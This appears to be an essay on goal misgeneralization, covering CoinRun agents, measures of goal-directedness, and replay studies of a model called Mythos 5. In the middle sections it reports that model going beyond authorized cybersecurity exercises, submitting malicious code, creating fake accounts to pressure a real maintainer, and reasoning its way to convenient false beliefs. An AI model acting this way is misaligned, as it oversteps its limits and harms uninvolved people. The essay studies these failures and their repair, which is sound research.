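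Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A network that always weighed the cheese against the corner, and gave nearer cheese more weight, could make the same choices. Either way, the network's unintended goal is not simply to reach the corner.

### Cheese, this cheese or relief from hunger

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give a more general reason to doubt that there is one definite goal. When a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. More formally, if a goal is described by conditions p₁ to pₙ, it is hard to say in general how having that goal differs from having a goal with one more condition, pₙ₊₁. They conclude from this and other difficulties that "goal-directedness cannot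 be measured objectively".

Their main target is a measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base on Dennett's intentional stance. They take a candidate goal U and consider how an agent pursuing U might behave at every level of competence, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the success of the best of these predictions compared with random guessing:

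MEG_U(π) = max E_π[log π_U(D | S) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, D is its move, S is what it observes, n is the number of available moves, and π_U is one of the predicted policies. In the paper's example, a mouse with two possible moves goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80 percent, and the score is about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

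We can apply this measure to the forked CoinRun level, with an agent that always goes right. If the coin is always at the end, the agent scores 0.69 for both "the coin" and "the end". If the coin is on the ledge in half the levels, the agent still scores 0.69 for "the end", but it scores 0 for "the coin" because knowing where the coin is no longer helps to predict the agent's move. These scores don't depend on the observer. But "get as far right as possible" also scores 0.69, so the measure doesn't distinguish it from "the end" in these levels.

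MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose and how finely we divide them. If we count the agent's own moves as the outcome, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a goal of making exactly those moves. The accurate-pursuit reading has a similar problem. If we choose the goal after seeing what the agent did, we can always choose one that it pursued accurately, just as the crude causal theory makes every representation accurate. The reading is informative only if we can also use the goal to predict what the agent will do in a test we haven't run yet. The goal "go to the wall" failed such a test when the wall became permeable.

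Rajcic and Søgaard's examples suggest many tests of this kind. In one, they ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. If it would, its goal wasn't that particular piece. We could also feed the mouse first, to see whether it only wanted relief from hunger. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that the goal of this behaviour is constant light, that its function is a constant oxygen supply, and that experiments with artificial light can establish the goal. Okasha thinks the biological details are wrong, and that the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. But the method still works, because artificial light can separate constant light from the benefit that normally comes with it.

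Some goals form a chain, as when the mouse gets the cheese and thereby relieves its hunger. Okasha argues that singling out one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard, but not enough, because we may have some choice about which of several true descriptions to call the goal without being free to add a false one. Similarly, we can choose whether to measure the distance from a farm to a village to the first house or to the church, but we can't choose what the distance to either one is.

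Tests can also help separate two possible goals when one is a means to the other. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It needed a key for each chest and got a reward only for opening chests. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. If it had pursued keys only as a means to open the chests on the screen, it would have left some behind. It might still have collected the extra keys for chests that could appear later, but a longer test with no new chests could provide evidence against that.

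Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be read from its raw connection strengths. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from the connection strengths which task each network had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, but acknowledge that their choice of program may explain the result. However, a sorting task is a poor substitute for a goal, and a failure to read connection strengths doesn't show that a network's activity is equally unreadable. Mini and colleagues, for example, found the location of the cheese represented in their network's activity.

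They also argue that a goal need not be wholly inside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. If so, inspecting the mouse alone might not reveal its goal, but the goal could still be an objective fact about the mouse and its surroundings or history, as teleosemantics holds. The difficulty of measuring a goal is a problem about how we can tell that a process is goal-directed, which Okasha separates from what makes it goal-directed.

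The granularity argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that goal-directedness is measured relative to a list of candidate goals and any finite set of tests will fit several of them. Some of those goals might lead to the same behaviour in every situation the agent could ever face, and a theory based on behaviour may then have to accept that it is indeterminate which one the agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. It can still be a fact that the coin agent wasn't heading for the coin in the altered levels.

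### Checking moves against the agent's own map

Deciding which goal to attribute to an agent would be easier if we knew what it believed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, first released in February 2026) combines tests of behaviour with an attempt to read an agent's beliefs from its internal activity. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. It receives a grid as text, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and moves one step at a time.

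The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The resulting map was correct for about 70 percent of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. The researchers then worked out which moves would be best if the map were accurate. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were best according to the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right according to the map.

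The coin agent's runs didn't allow this comparison. If a move is bad in the real grid but good on the agent's own map, a false belief can explain it without a different goal. A blurred map will sometimes favour a bad move by chance, which may account for some of the 57.9 percent. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, perhaps because the researchers reduced a blurred location to a single square. When they altered the model's activity to change where it represented the agent or the goal, its choice of move changed only if they altered all layers at once. The map may therefore show what information is present in the model without showing what guides its moves.

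Even though the prompt here states the goal, the model didn't act on that goal alone. In one set of grids, the researchers placed a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key was on one of them, the model collected it 67.3 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal didn't fully suppress this association.

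Their method starts from the goal in the prompt and measures how well the moves serve it, given the map, so it doesn't discover a goal from scratch. For the coin agent, we would have to run the comparison once for each candidate goal and train the probe on levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end. If the map showed the coin on the ledge and the agent still ran right, a false belief about the coin's position would no longer be a good explanation. "The end", "as far right as possible" and "keep moving right" would all remain candidate goals.

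## Language models that can state the intended goal

The coin agent could not take instructions in words, but many current agents are language models, which receive their tasks in words and can usually explain them. Suppose one of these plays CoinRun from a written description of each screen, with the instruction to reach the coin. When asked, it correctly states its task and says that the coin is on the ledge, but it then walks to the right-hand end of the level instead.

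This agent has at least two relevant parts, a representation of the instruction and whatever steers its moves. The representation can be accurate while the steering state is about something else. It was unclear whether the original coin agent's network represented coins at all. The language model plainly has a usable idea of the coin and of what the designers want, so we need to find out whether that idea guides its moves at all.

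### Understanding and caring

Soares thinks that many people take false comfort from this kind of understanding, because developers need the AI to pursue the right concept of happiness, not just to have it somewhere in its network. He often meets people who regard an AI's wrong concept of happiness as a "skill issue" that a smarter AI wouldn't have. Language models make this view tempting because, as he points out, even GPT-4 could explain why drugging isolated people with opioids doesn't count as making them happy. He agrees that an AI powerful enough to transform the world will probably know this too.

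He argues that the two can have separate origins. Developers might reward an AI when it makes people happy, which shapes what it pursues, and separately teach something to observe the world and work out what people mean by happiness. In extreme cases, the target produced by the first process could be wildly different from the concept produced by the second, even though the developers used the word "happy" for both. Further observation would then improve the concept without changing the target. Similarly, teaching our CoinRun player more about coins might only make it better at answering questions about them.

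This shows that understanding the intended goal isn't enough to make a model pursue it, but not how often models understand a goal without pursuing it in practice. The best reply to Soares is that understanding and pursuit may not be separate in an agent trained to follow instructions, because the stated goal can itself determine what the agent pursues. Suppose that each training level contains a coin, a gem and a flag in different places, and that the instruction names one of them at random. An agent with a single fixed target earns the reward in about a third of the levels, while an agent that goes to whatever the instruction names earns it in all of them. Training would favour agents whose choice of target depends on what they understand the instruction to mean. Such an agent does get better at choosing the intended target as its understanding improves.

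There is some evidence that words can steer a model in this way. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had gained access to other people's systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. Researchers replayed the run of one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points near its harmful actions, and inserted a user message limiting the task to the systems it named. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90 percent of replays. The figure fell to 55 percent one turn after the message, 45 percent after two turns and 40 percent after three.

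The sentence did change the model's behavior, but its effect faded quickly, even though the model presumably understood it as well three turns later as it had at first. This supports the reply to Soares, because a stated limit changed what the model did. But it also shows that the effect of understanding on behavior can weaken while the understanding stays the same.

Varied instructions can distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the gem, but they can't distinguish "do what the instruction means" from "produce whatever the grader accepts" if the two always coincide in training. An agent with the second goal would also need an excellent understanding of instructions, but it would use that understanding to produce what the grader accepts.

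### "What's 6?"

In an early example with a language model, Shah and colleagues (2022) showed DeepMind's Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Every sample had two unknown variables, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. The intended goal was to evaluate the expression without unnecessary questions. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?".

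On the accurate-pursuit reading, Gopher had learned the goal of asking a question and then evaluating the expression. That goal fits all ten samples, and asking "What's 6?" serves it, so Gopher need not have been mistaken about 6 or anything else.

On the misrepresentation reading, Gopher's goal was to evaluate the expression without asking unnecessary questions, but it misjudged which questions were necessary. It may have mistaken 6 for an unknown whose value only the user could supply. Or it may have recognized 6 as a number but wrongly concluded that this user always wanted a question first.

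We could try to distinguish these possibilities by giving an odd reply. Suppose the expression is 6 + 2 and the user answers the model's question with "9". A model that treated 6 as an unknown should substitute 9 and answer 11. A model that asked only because a question comes before the answer might ignore the reply and answer 8. But an answer of 11 wouldn't be conclusive, because the computer used the values it received in all ten samples, and Gopher may have copied that step.

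The more obvious test is to tell the model that there is no need to ask about numbers. But that sentence can both inform and instruct, a difficulty that didn't arise with the coin agent. If the model stops asking, we may have corrected a false belief about 6, or we may have given it a new goal by telling it how to behave.

Gopher may not have been pursuing any goal in the dialogue. It was trained to predict text, and "What's 6?" is a reasonable continuation of a transcript in which the computer has asked a question every time. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model has beliefs and desires only if it has both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive. A few lines of arithmetic dialogue are much weaker evidence of a stable disposition than behaviour over a long task.

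### What the model's words are about

"What's 6?" is a question about the number six, whatever Gopher was doing when it produced it, because that is how people use the numeral. Externalists hold more generally that the content of a word or thought depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as the word's history and the community that uses it. The philosopher Tyler Burge's best-known example is a patient who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but only because the word has its usual meaning when he uses it, rather than referring to a broader complaint that can also affect thighs.

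Cappelen and Dever apply externalism to AI systems. In their story, a bank's credit-scoring program gives an applicant called Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network's roughly 150,000 connections doesn't answer her question. The bank then turns to the program's history. The program had repeatedly adjusted itself to bring its scores closer to those human assessors had given in millions of old cases.

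On this approach, the word "coin" can refer to coins when our CoinRun player uses it, however badly the player applies it. The word could therefore tie the player's goal to coins even if the player's conception of them is faulty, which gives the misrepresentation reading support it lacked in the original case. If the player has read the word "coin" and thinks it refers to whatever lies at the end of a level, it has misunderstood the word, much as Burge's patient misunderstood "arthritis".

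But this content would have to pass from the word to the state that guides the moves. Lucie also points to the number 13,483, the output of a neuron in the middle of the network, and asks what it means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing on its own. She is sceptical, but externalism about the final score doesn't show that the bank is wrong, because people rely on the score as a measure of creditworthiness and nobody relies on the neuron's output as a measure of anything. Likewise, a community uses the word "coin", but no community uses the pattern of activity that sends the player to the right.

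The player's goal could get its content from the instruction if the state that steers the player were a copy of the instruction. We could test this by replacing "coin" with "gem" in the instruction. If the player still walks to the right-hand end, the word probably isn't steering it, and the word's content gives us no reason to think the player's goal is about coins. If the player goes to gems when told "gem" but to the right-hand end when told "coin", the word does steer it, and something has gone wrong with "coin" in particular. That result would be the best case for saying that the goal is about the coin but misrepresents it.

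Even then, a state can depend on a word without inheriting its content. Someone who speaks no Italian can learn to press a button whenever she hears "fuoco", though her aim has nothing to do with fire. We would want the player to respond the same way to "the round gold thing" or to the word for coin in another language, and to adjust if we explained what coins are. Chalmers reports that one method for editing what a model takes to be true handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that it acts on the words rather than on a concept they share. A steering state could also be tied to a word rather than to the concept it expresses.

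### Representing a proposition and having it as a goal

Chalmers explains why we learn little from finding a concept in a network. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". So we need to know both the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it, which might be belief, desire or supposition.

In our CoinRun player, the proposition "I reach the coin" is part of a true belief about what the designers want. That leaves open whether it is also a goal. Chalmers imagines a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. His example has a chess program that has the goal of winning, judges that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move. Two logs for the player would account for the same walk to the right:

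| | If it wants the end | If it wants the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about the task | The designers want me to reach the coin | The designers want me to reach the coin |
| Goal | I reach the right-hand end | I reach the coin |
| Judgement about the level | The coin is on the ledge | The coin is at the right-hand end |

Chalmers describes a common principle that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Walking right would bring the player to the coin only if the coin were at the end, and the player has told us that it isn't. If its answer expresses the belief that guides its moves, the principle rules out the second log. Anyone who wants to keep that log has to say that the player's answer and its moves are based on different beliefs.

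Current interpretability methods can't yet identify the goal. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers altered a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. He notes that this method applies to belief or knowledge but not, as it stands, to goals, and suggests that researchers might extend it with output sentences such as "My goal is that ...". But our player can already produce the right sentence about its task, so researchers who rely on such sentences could mistake a report of the instruction for a goal.

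An experiment on the board game Othello is a better example to follow. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves alone, then used probes to read the state of each square from the model's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a powerful probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never represented the board. So the researchers altered the supposed representation, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. To apply this to goals, we would alter the player's representation of the instruction, leave its representation of the level unchanged, and see whether it walked somewhere else.

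### Correcting the model's facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered a real case of this kind in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the most severe case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

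During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. This suggests that its goal was only to complete a permitted exercise and that it falsely believed the maintainer was simulated. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated replays. The researchers edited the running summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and lay outside the authorized scope. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate stayed the same. With all 16 clarifications, the model still attacked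 or prepared an attack in every run.

An explicit order worked much better than the clarifications alone. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it carried on in only 3 of 25 runs. The clarifications had already given the model reasons to stop, so this result supports the view that stated goals can steer a model's behavior. It is still alarming that a direct prohibition failed three times, although developers would normally put one in the instructions rather than in a summary.

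This result rules out the simplest form of the false-belief explanation. The model's answers changed as they would if the clarifications had corrected its belief, but its conduct didn't change. A false belief may have returned when the model resumed work, though. In replays with all 16 clarifications, it said more often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model check the evidence Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime. That evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and favoured a link in only one.

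They call this "motivated reasoning" because the invalid arguments they found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model argued that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be part of it and the maintainer must belong to the designers. This argument is circular. If the diagnosis is right, the model acted on a false belief, but its drive to finish the task helped produce that belief. Williams's drinker would be similar if he admitted, when asked, that the bottle held petrol, but found a new reason to call it gin each time he reached for it.

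Anthropic found the same bias in its own incident, where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from that run on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real. The model could recognize the evidence, so being better at reading it wouldn't obviously have helped.

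Anthropic also changed the evidence and measured conduct, with results that differed between models:

| Replays by | Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Mythos 5 | 16 clarifications that the target was real and out of scope | Continued in every run |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Mythos 5 | The clarifications and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |
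| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Hints that the system was real | Acted about as often as before |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | One unambiguous line saying the system was real | Never used the original route |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in every run, compared with 5.5 percent otherwise |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack | Attacked significantly less often |

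A false belief explains Opus 4.7's behavior fairly well. It correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and evidence against that assumption changed its behavior. The internal research model's behavior also depended on what it believed. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it never attacked, but it always searched for simulated targets instead.

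The results for Mythos 5 are harder to combine. Suppose that an agent expects a benefit of 6 from an attack and counts harm to a real person as a cost of h, and that q is its probability that the person is real. It attacks when

6 > qh

If h is 5, the model attacks regardless of what it believes, but if h is 20, it stops once q passes 0.3. The replays with 16 clarifications suggest a low h, because the model kept going while saying that a real person would be harmed. Anthropic's results look more like a high h, with hints that didn't raise q far enough. At one point in the run, hints raised the share of replays in which the model noted that the system might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent, with no clear effect on its actions. With the unambiguous line, the model stopped using the original route. In 22 percent of the replays with that line, it looked for a simulated way to do the same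 thing, which would be pointless if it didn't care whether the target was real. But the two sets of replays involved different incidents and put the information in different places, so the contrast may not reflect anything stable about what the model values.

The formula also assumes that the model uses the same q when it answers questions and when it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The model might then have the right belief and some concern for the maintainer when it answers a question, but use neither while it works on a task. Asking the model about its goal would then tell us little about what guided the attack.

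Another possible explanation is habit. The edited summary still contained a record of the attack so far and a plan for continuing it, and Anthropic's reminders lost much of their effect after a few turns of the model's own activity. A tendency to continue whatever is already under way would explain this without a goal of harming anyone or a false belief about the maintainer. The model would then resemble a coin agent that keeps moving right.

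Mythos 5 may also have suspected, correctly, that the replays were simulations. This probably explains little of its behavior, since only 9 percent of the replays showed it considering whether the results it was getting were simulated. Such suspicion is a bigger problem with newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, so we can't tell whether it cared more about the maintainer or only recognized the test. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three of them.

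These incidents may not be goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which requires correct feedback in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but their rate didn't rise during training, which is evidence against the reward directly encouraging such reasoning.

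## What the description changes in diagnosis and repair

The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack tried two repairs. Giving the model facts about its target changed its answers but not its behavior, while ordering it to stop usually worked. Facts are a suitable repair for an agent with a false belief, but an agent that is pursuing the wrong thing may need an order. The two readings of the coin agent, if they have any practical use, should likewise help its designers decide which repair to try first.

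Suppose a courier keeps leaving your parcels at number 12 instead of number 21. If his list has the wrong number, you can give him the right one. If you told him to look for the blue door and he counts turquoise as blue, you can show him a few doors of each colour. If he is giving the parcels to a friend at number 12, neither correction will help, and his employer will have to give him a reason to stop. If he wants to deliver them correctly but also wants to finish early, his employer could pay him more for correct deliveries.

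### Four faults and their repairs

The coin agent could have a fault of any of these kinds.

| Fault | Repair | Observation that would show the repair worked for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin and falsely believes that the coin is at the right-hand end | Information about the coin's position, or better perception | Without retraining, it follows the information to the coin, and goes right again when the information puts the coin there |
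| It wants the coin but has a faulty conception of it | Training examples in which the coin and the end come apart | It finds coins in kinds of places that the new examples never used, and the state that used to respond to bare ends no longer does |
| It wants the right-hand end | A change in what steers its moves | It moves differently, although what it detects and predicts about the level stays the same |
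| It wants both | A change in how much each one counts | It accepts a longer detour from the end to reach the coin |

A single successful run won't show which repair has worked. In the forked level, the agent that values the coin at 10 and the end at 4 goes right whenever its probability p that the coin is there exceeds 0.3, so it goes right at p = 0.4. It will go to the ledge instead if evidence lowers p to 0.2, or if training lowers the value of the end to 1, which raises the threshold to 0.45. If p is back at 0.4 in the next level, the agent that only received evidence will go right again, but the retrained agent will go to the ledge.

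Designers could also freeze the layers that process the screen and retrain only the later layers, which choose the moves, on levels with coins in varied places. If the agent quickly learned to collect coins, the frozen layers must already have carried information about where the coins were, and the fault probably lay in how the agent used it. If it learned only after the earlier layers were retrained too, it probably couldn't pick out coins before. This test needs a control, because even untrained layers pass on much of what is on the screen. The control could be the same test on a network first trained on levels with invisible coins.

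### Moving the coin during training

The simplest repair is to train on levels where the coin isn't always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels, their agents were far less likely to run past it, and moving it in a higher percentage helped more.

The small number is surprising because the agents had so little to gain. An agent that ignored the coin but always reached the end would still earn the full reward of 10 in 98 percent of the training levels. Its average would be at least 9.8, so learning to look for the coin could add at most 0.2 per level.

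This success doesn't favour either reading. Training with displaced coins may have taught the agents what a coin is, or it may have given them the goal of reaching it. Varied levels also prevented the fault rather than correcting it in agents that already had it, so the success doesn't show what was wrong with the agents that never saw a displaced coin.

The monster gridworld raises the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone, they collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

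The 25-step agents received correct rewards. They sometimes gained a point for eating an apple and never gained one for picking up a shield. But they had hardly ever been in a grid without monsters. Longer episodes let an agent learn a fact about the world, that the monsters run out. They also let it learn that shields are useless from then on, which could change what it pursues. To separate these two effects, researchers could train a 25-step agent that also predicts how many monsters will be on the grid ten steps later. If it predicted more monsters while looking at an empty grid, a false expectation could explain why it collects shields. If it predicted none and still collected them, it would look more like an agent that values shields, provided the prediction draws on whatever guides its moves.

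Waiting for an agent to correct itself after deployment can allow long-lasting or permanent damage. Shah and colleagues also built a gridworld in which an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As the agent became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree, and further learning could not bring them back.

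### Retraining an agent that already has a goal

Training a finished agent on a new goal may leave the old one in place. Brown and Young model this with a list of values, w, one for each feature an object can have. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If every feature is equally easy to learn, training on an object with features φ changes the list roughly as follows:

w_new = w_old + ((v − φ · w_old) / ‖φ‖²) φ

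Here v is the value at which training stops raising the object's value, φ · w_old is the object's current value, and ‖φ‖² is the number of features the object has. The update changes only the values of those features.

We can treat "coin" and "at the end" as two features, although Brown and Young tested their model on colours and shapes. Let v be 4. Training with the coin at the end raises each feature's value from 0 to 2. If we then train the agent on coins in other places, the coin's value rises to 4 and the end's value stays at 2. The odds in this model are e^(4 − 2), so the retrained agent will choose the coin about seven times as often as the end. It will usually pass our test, even though the end still has a positive value.

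Under this model, if both targets are available during training and only one earns the reward, training lowers the value of the other. Levels used for retraining should therefore make the agent choose between the coin and the end of the level, and tests should include levels where the coin is far away or missing.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct agents partway through training. Their agent was a mouse in a maze whose cheese always lay in a region at the top-right corner, and they varied the size of this region from 1 to 10. Two thirds of the way through, they paused training and gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, 300 samples of the mouse's behaviour. In 80 percent of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

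The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, without training it there, and formed 1,800 pairs from 158 of its runs. GPT-4 chose the better run in each pair, and the researchers used its choices to train a model that scores behaviour. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with this model's scores as its reward. For seven of the ten region sizes, it did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere than a mouse trained throughout on the ordinary reward. For the other three, it did about as well.

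GPT-4 was right 77 percent of the time about whether a path reached the cheese, but it could solve only 10 percent of the mazes itself. So a supervisor doesn't need to be able to do the task. But the method gave no improvement when the region where the cheese could appear had a size of 1, which meant the cheese was always in the same place. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, an agent that heads for the corner also reaches the cheese, so even a better judge has no reason to penalize it.

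Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the feedback encouraged the mouse to explore and recognize cues by penalizing it for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. This explanation includes both a change in what the mouse pursues and an improvement in what it perceives. We can't tell from the scores alone which of the two was responsible for the result.

### Searching for the levels that matter

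Varied training requires someone to think of the right variation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose searching for levels where the agent does badly, using its regret. This is the difference between the most reward any policy could expect in a level and what the agent's policy can expect:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

In the forked level, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the end and 10 when the coin is on the ledge. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so levels with the coin on the ledge have little effect on training if they are rare. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The adversary keeps picking levels with the coin on the ledge as long as the agent ignores the coin.

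Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about each method, with rewards scaled to a maximum of 1. Real training stops a little short of the best possible score, say by 0.01. If the coin is away from the end of the level in at most 1 percent of levels, ordinary training could stop at an agent that pursues the end, because ignoring the coin lowers its average score by at most 0.01. Minimax-regret training couldn't stop there, because the adversary would choose only the levels where the agent fails. An agent within 0.01 of the minimax optimum is within 0.01 of the best possible score on every mix of the available levels.

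The experiments used a mouse in three types of maze. In two of them, ordinary training failed until about 10 percent of the levels separated the intended goal from the proxy, while in the third 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not always enough. In the maze where the cheese usually lay in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent, and some worked with less. One method that edits its own levels worked even when none of the original levels separated the goal from the proxy, as long as its edits could move the cheese.

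The method depends on estimating regret well. One of the two types of maze that needed about 10 percent has keys and chests, and the mouse is rewarded only for opening chests. The practical version of the method uses the mouse's highest score so far in a level as its estimate of the best possible score. When keys are plentiful and chests are rare, the mouse seldom scores highly by chance, so the method underestimates its regret. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in these mazes. When the researchers gave it the true maximum score, it resisted goal misgeneralization at every nonzero percentage they tried.

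Both theorems concern only policies and rewards. They apply both to an agent that has corrected its idea of the coin and to one that has replaced one goal with another, so success with this method isn't evidence for one reading over the other. The guarantee also assumes that designers can create the levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

### Where mitigation stands

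Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) have since developed a better estimate of regret and a better way to generate levels, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Together these outperform earlier methods, especially in larger environments. They address the weakness that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found, but Mead and colleagues aimed to improve generalization overall. Someone would have to test the methods on levels with keys and chests to see how well they prevent goal misgeneralization.

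Developers can also try to influence what a language model learns from ambiguous training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about a "Charter". They then trained it on tasks where following the Charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action, and tested it on tasks where they led to different actions. The Charter text could give the model new beliefs and affect which way it generalized. It worked less well when the model had read only descriptions of a behaviour and seen no examples.

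This is close to the coin agent's situation, except that the model had another source of information about the intended goal. But the model could have learned from the text what its developers wanted, or come to care about the Charter, or both. To tell which, we would need to compare what the model could say about the Charter with what it did when following the Charter conflicted with something else it pursued.

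In long tasks, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it, according to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). One common method uses a second model to score each step of an agent's reasoning. Most of the evidence for this method comes from mathematics, where a grader can check each step. That evidence doesn't show that the method would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

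Designers can also train several models that all fit the training data and have the agent ask a human when they disagree. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent may be too cautious if it acts only when all the models agree. In CoinRun, one model might favour the coin and another the end of the level, and asking a human where the two routes split would be enough to settle which goal was intended. But if every model had learned to go right, they wouldn't disagree there, so the agent wouldn't ask.

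By late 2026, researchers can often prevent goal misgeneralization in small games if they can find or generate situations that separate the goals. They have no comparable guarantee for agents in the open world. Shah and colleagues note that countless features stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war, and nobody can vary them all. A successful repair is also evidence only about the conditions tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about training on an easier task than the one developers care about. Good performance has to carry over to the real task, and then continue from training into deployment.

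### Whether greater capability helps

Greater capability might correct misrepresentation but make the accurate pursuit of a wrong goal worse. A more capable agent might get better at finding the coin if that were its goal, but if its goal were the right-hand end, it might only get there more reliably.

Friedl and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the first part. They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent will always answer a question correctly if it has enough information to work out the answer. This result concerns the agent's beliefs and doesn't imply that the agent will use them to pursue the intended goal.

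The planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe supports the second part. If its reward model is biased, better predictions can make it more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome. Suppose that reaching the far wall causes the designers 5 units of damage. An agent that gets there in half its attempts causes an expected 2.5 units per attempt. If better planning raises its success rate to 95 percent, the expected damage rises to 4.75 units.

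But this example doesn't fit either reading neatly. The agent has misrepresented something, because its biased reward model makes a false forecast. Yet better planning makes the outcome worse, while a more accurate reward model would make it better. "Capability" covers both planning and the accuracy of the reward model, so the effect of greater capability depends on which one improves.

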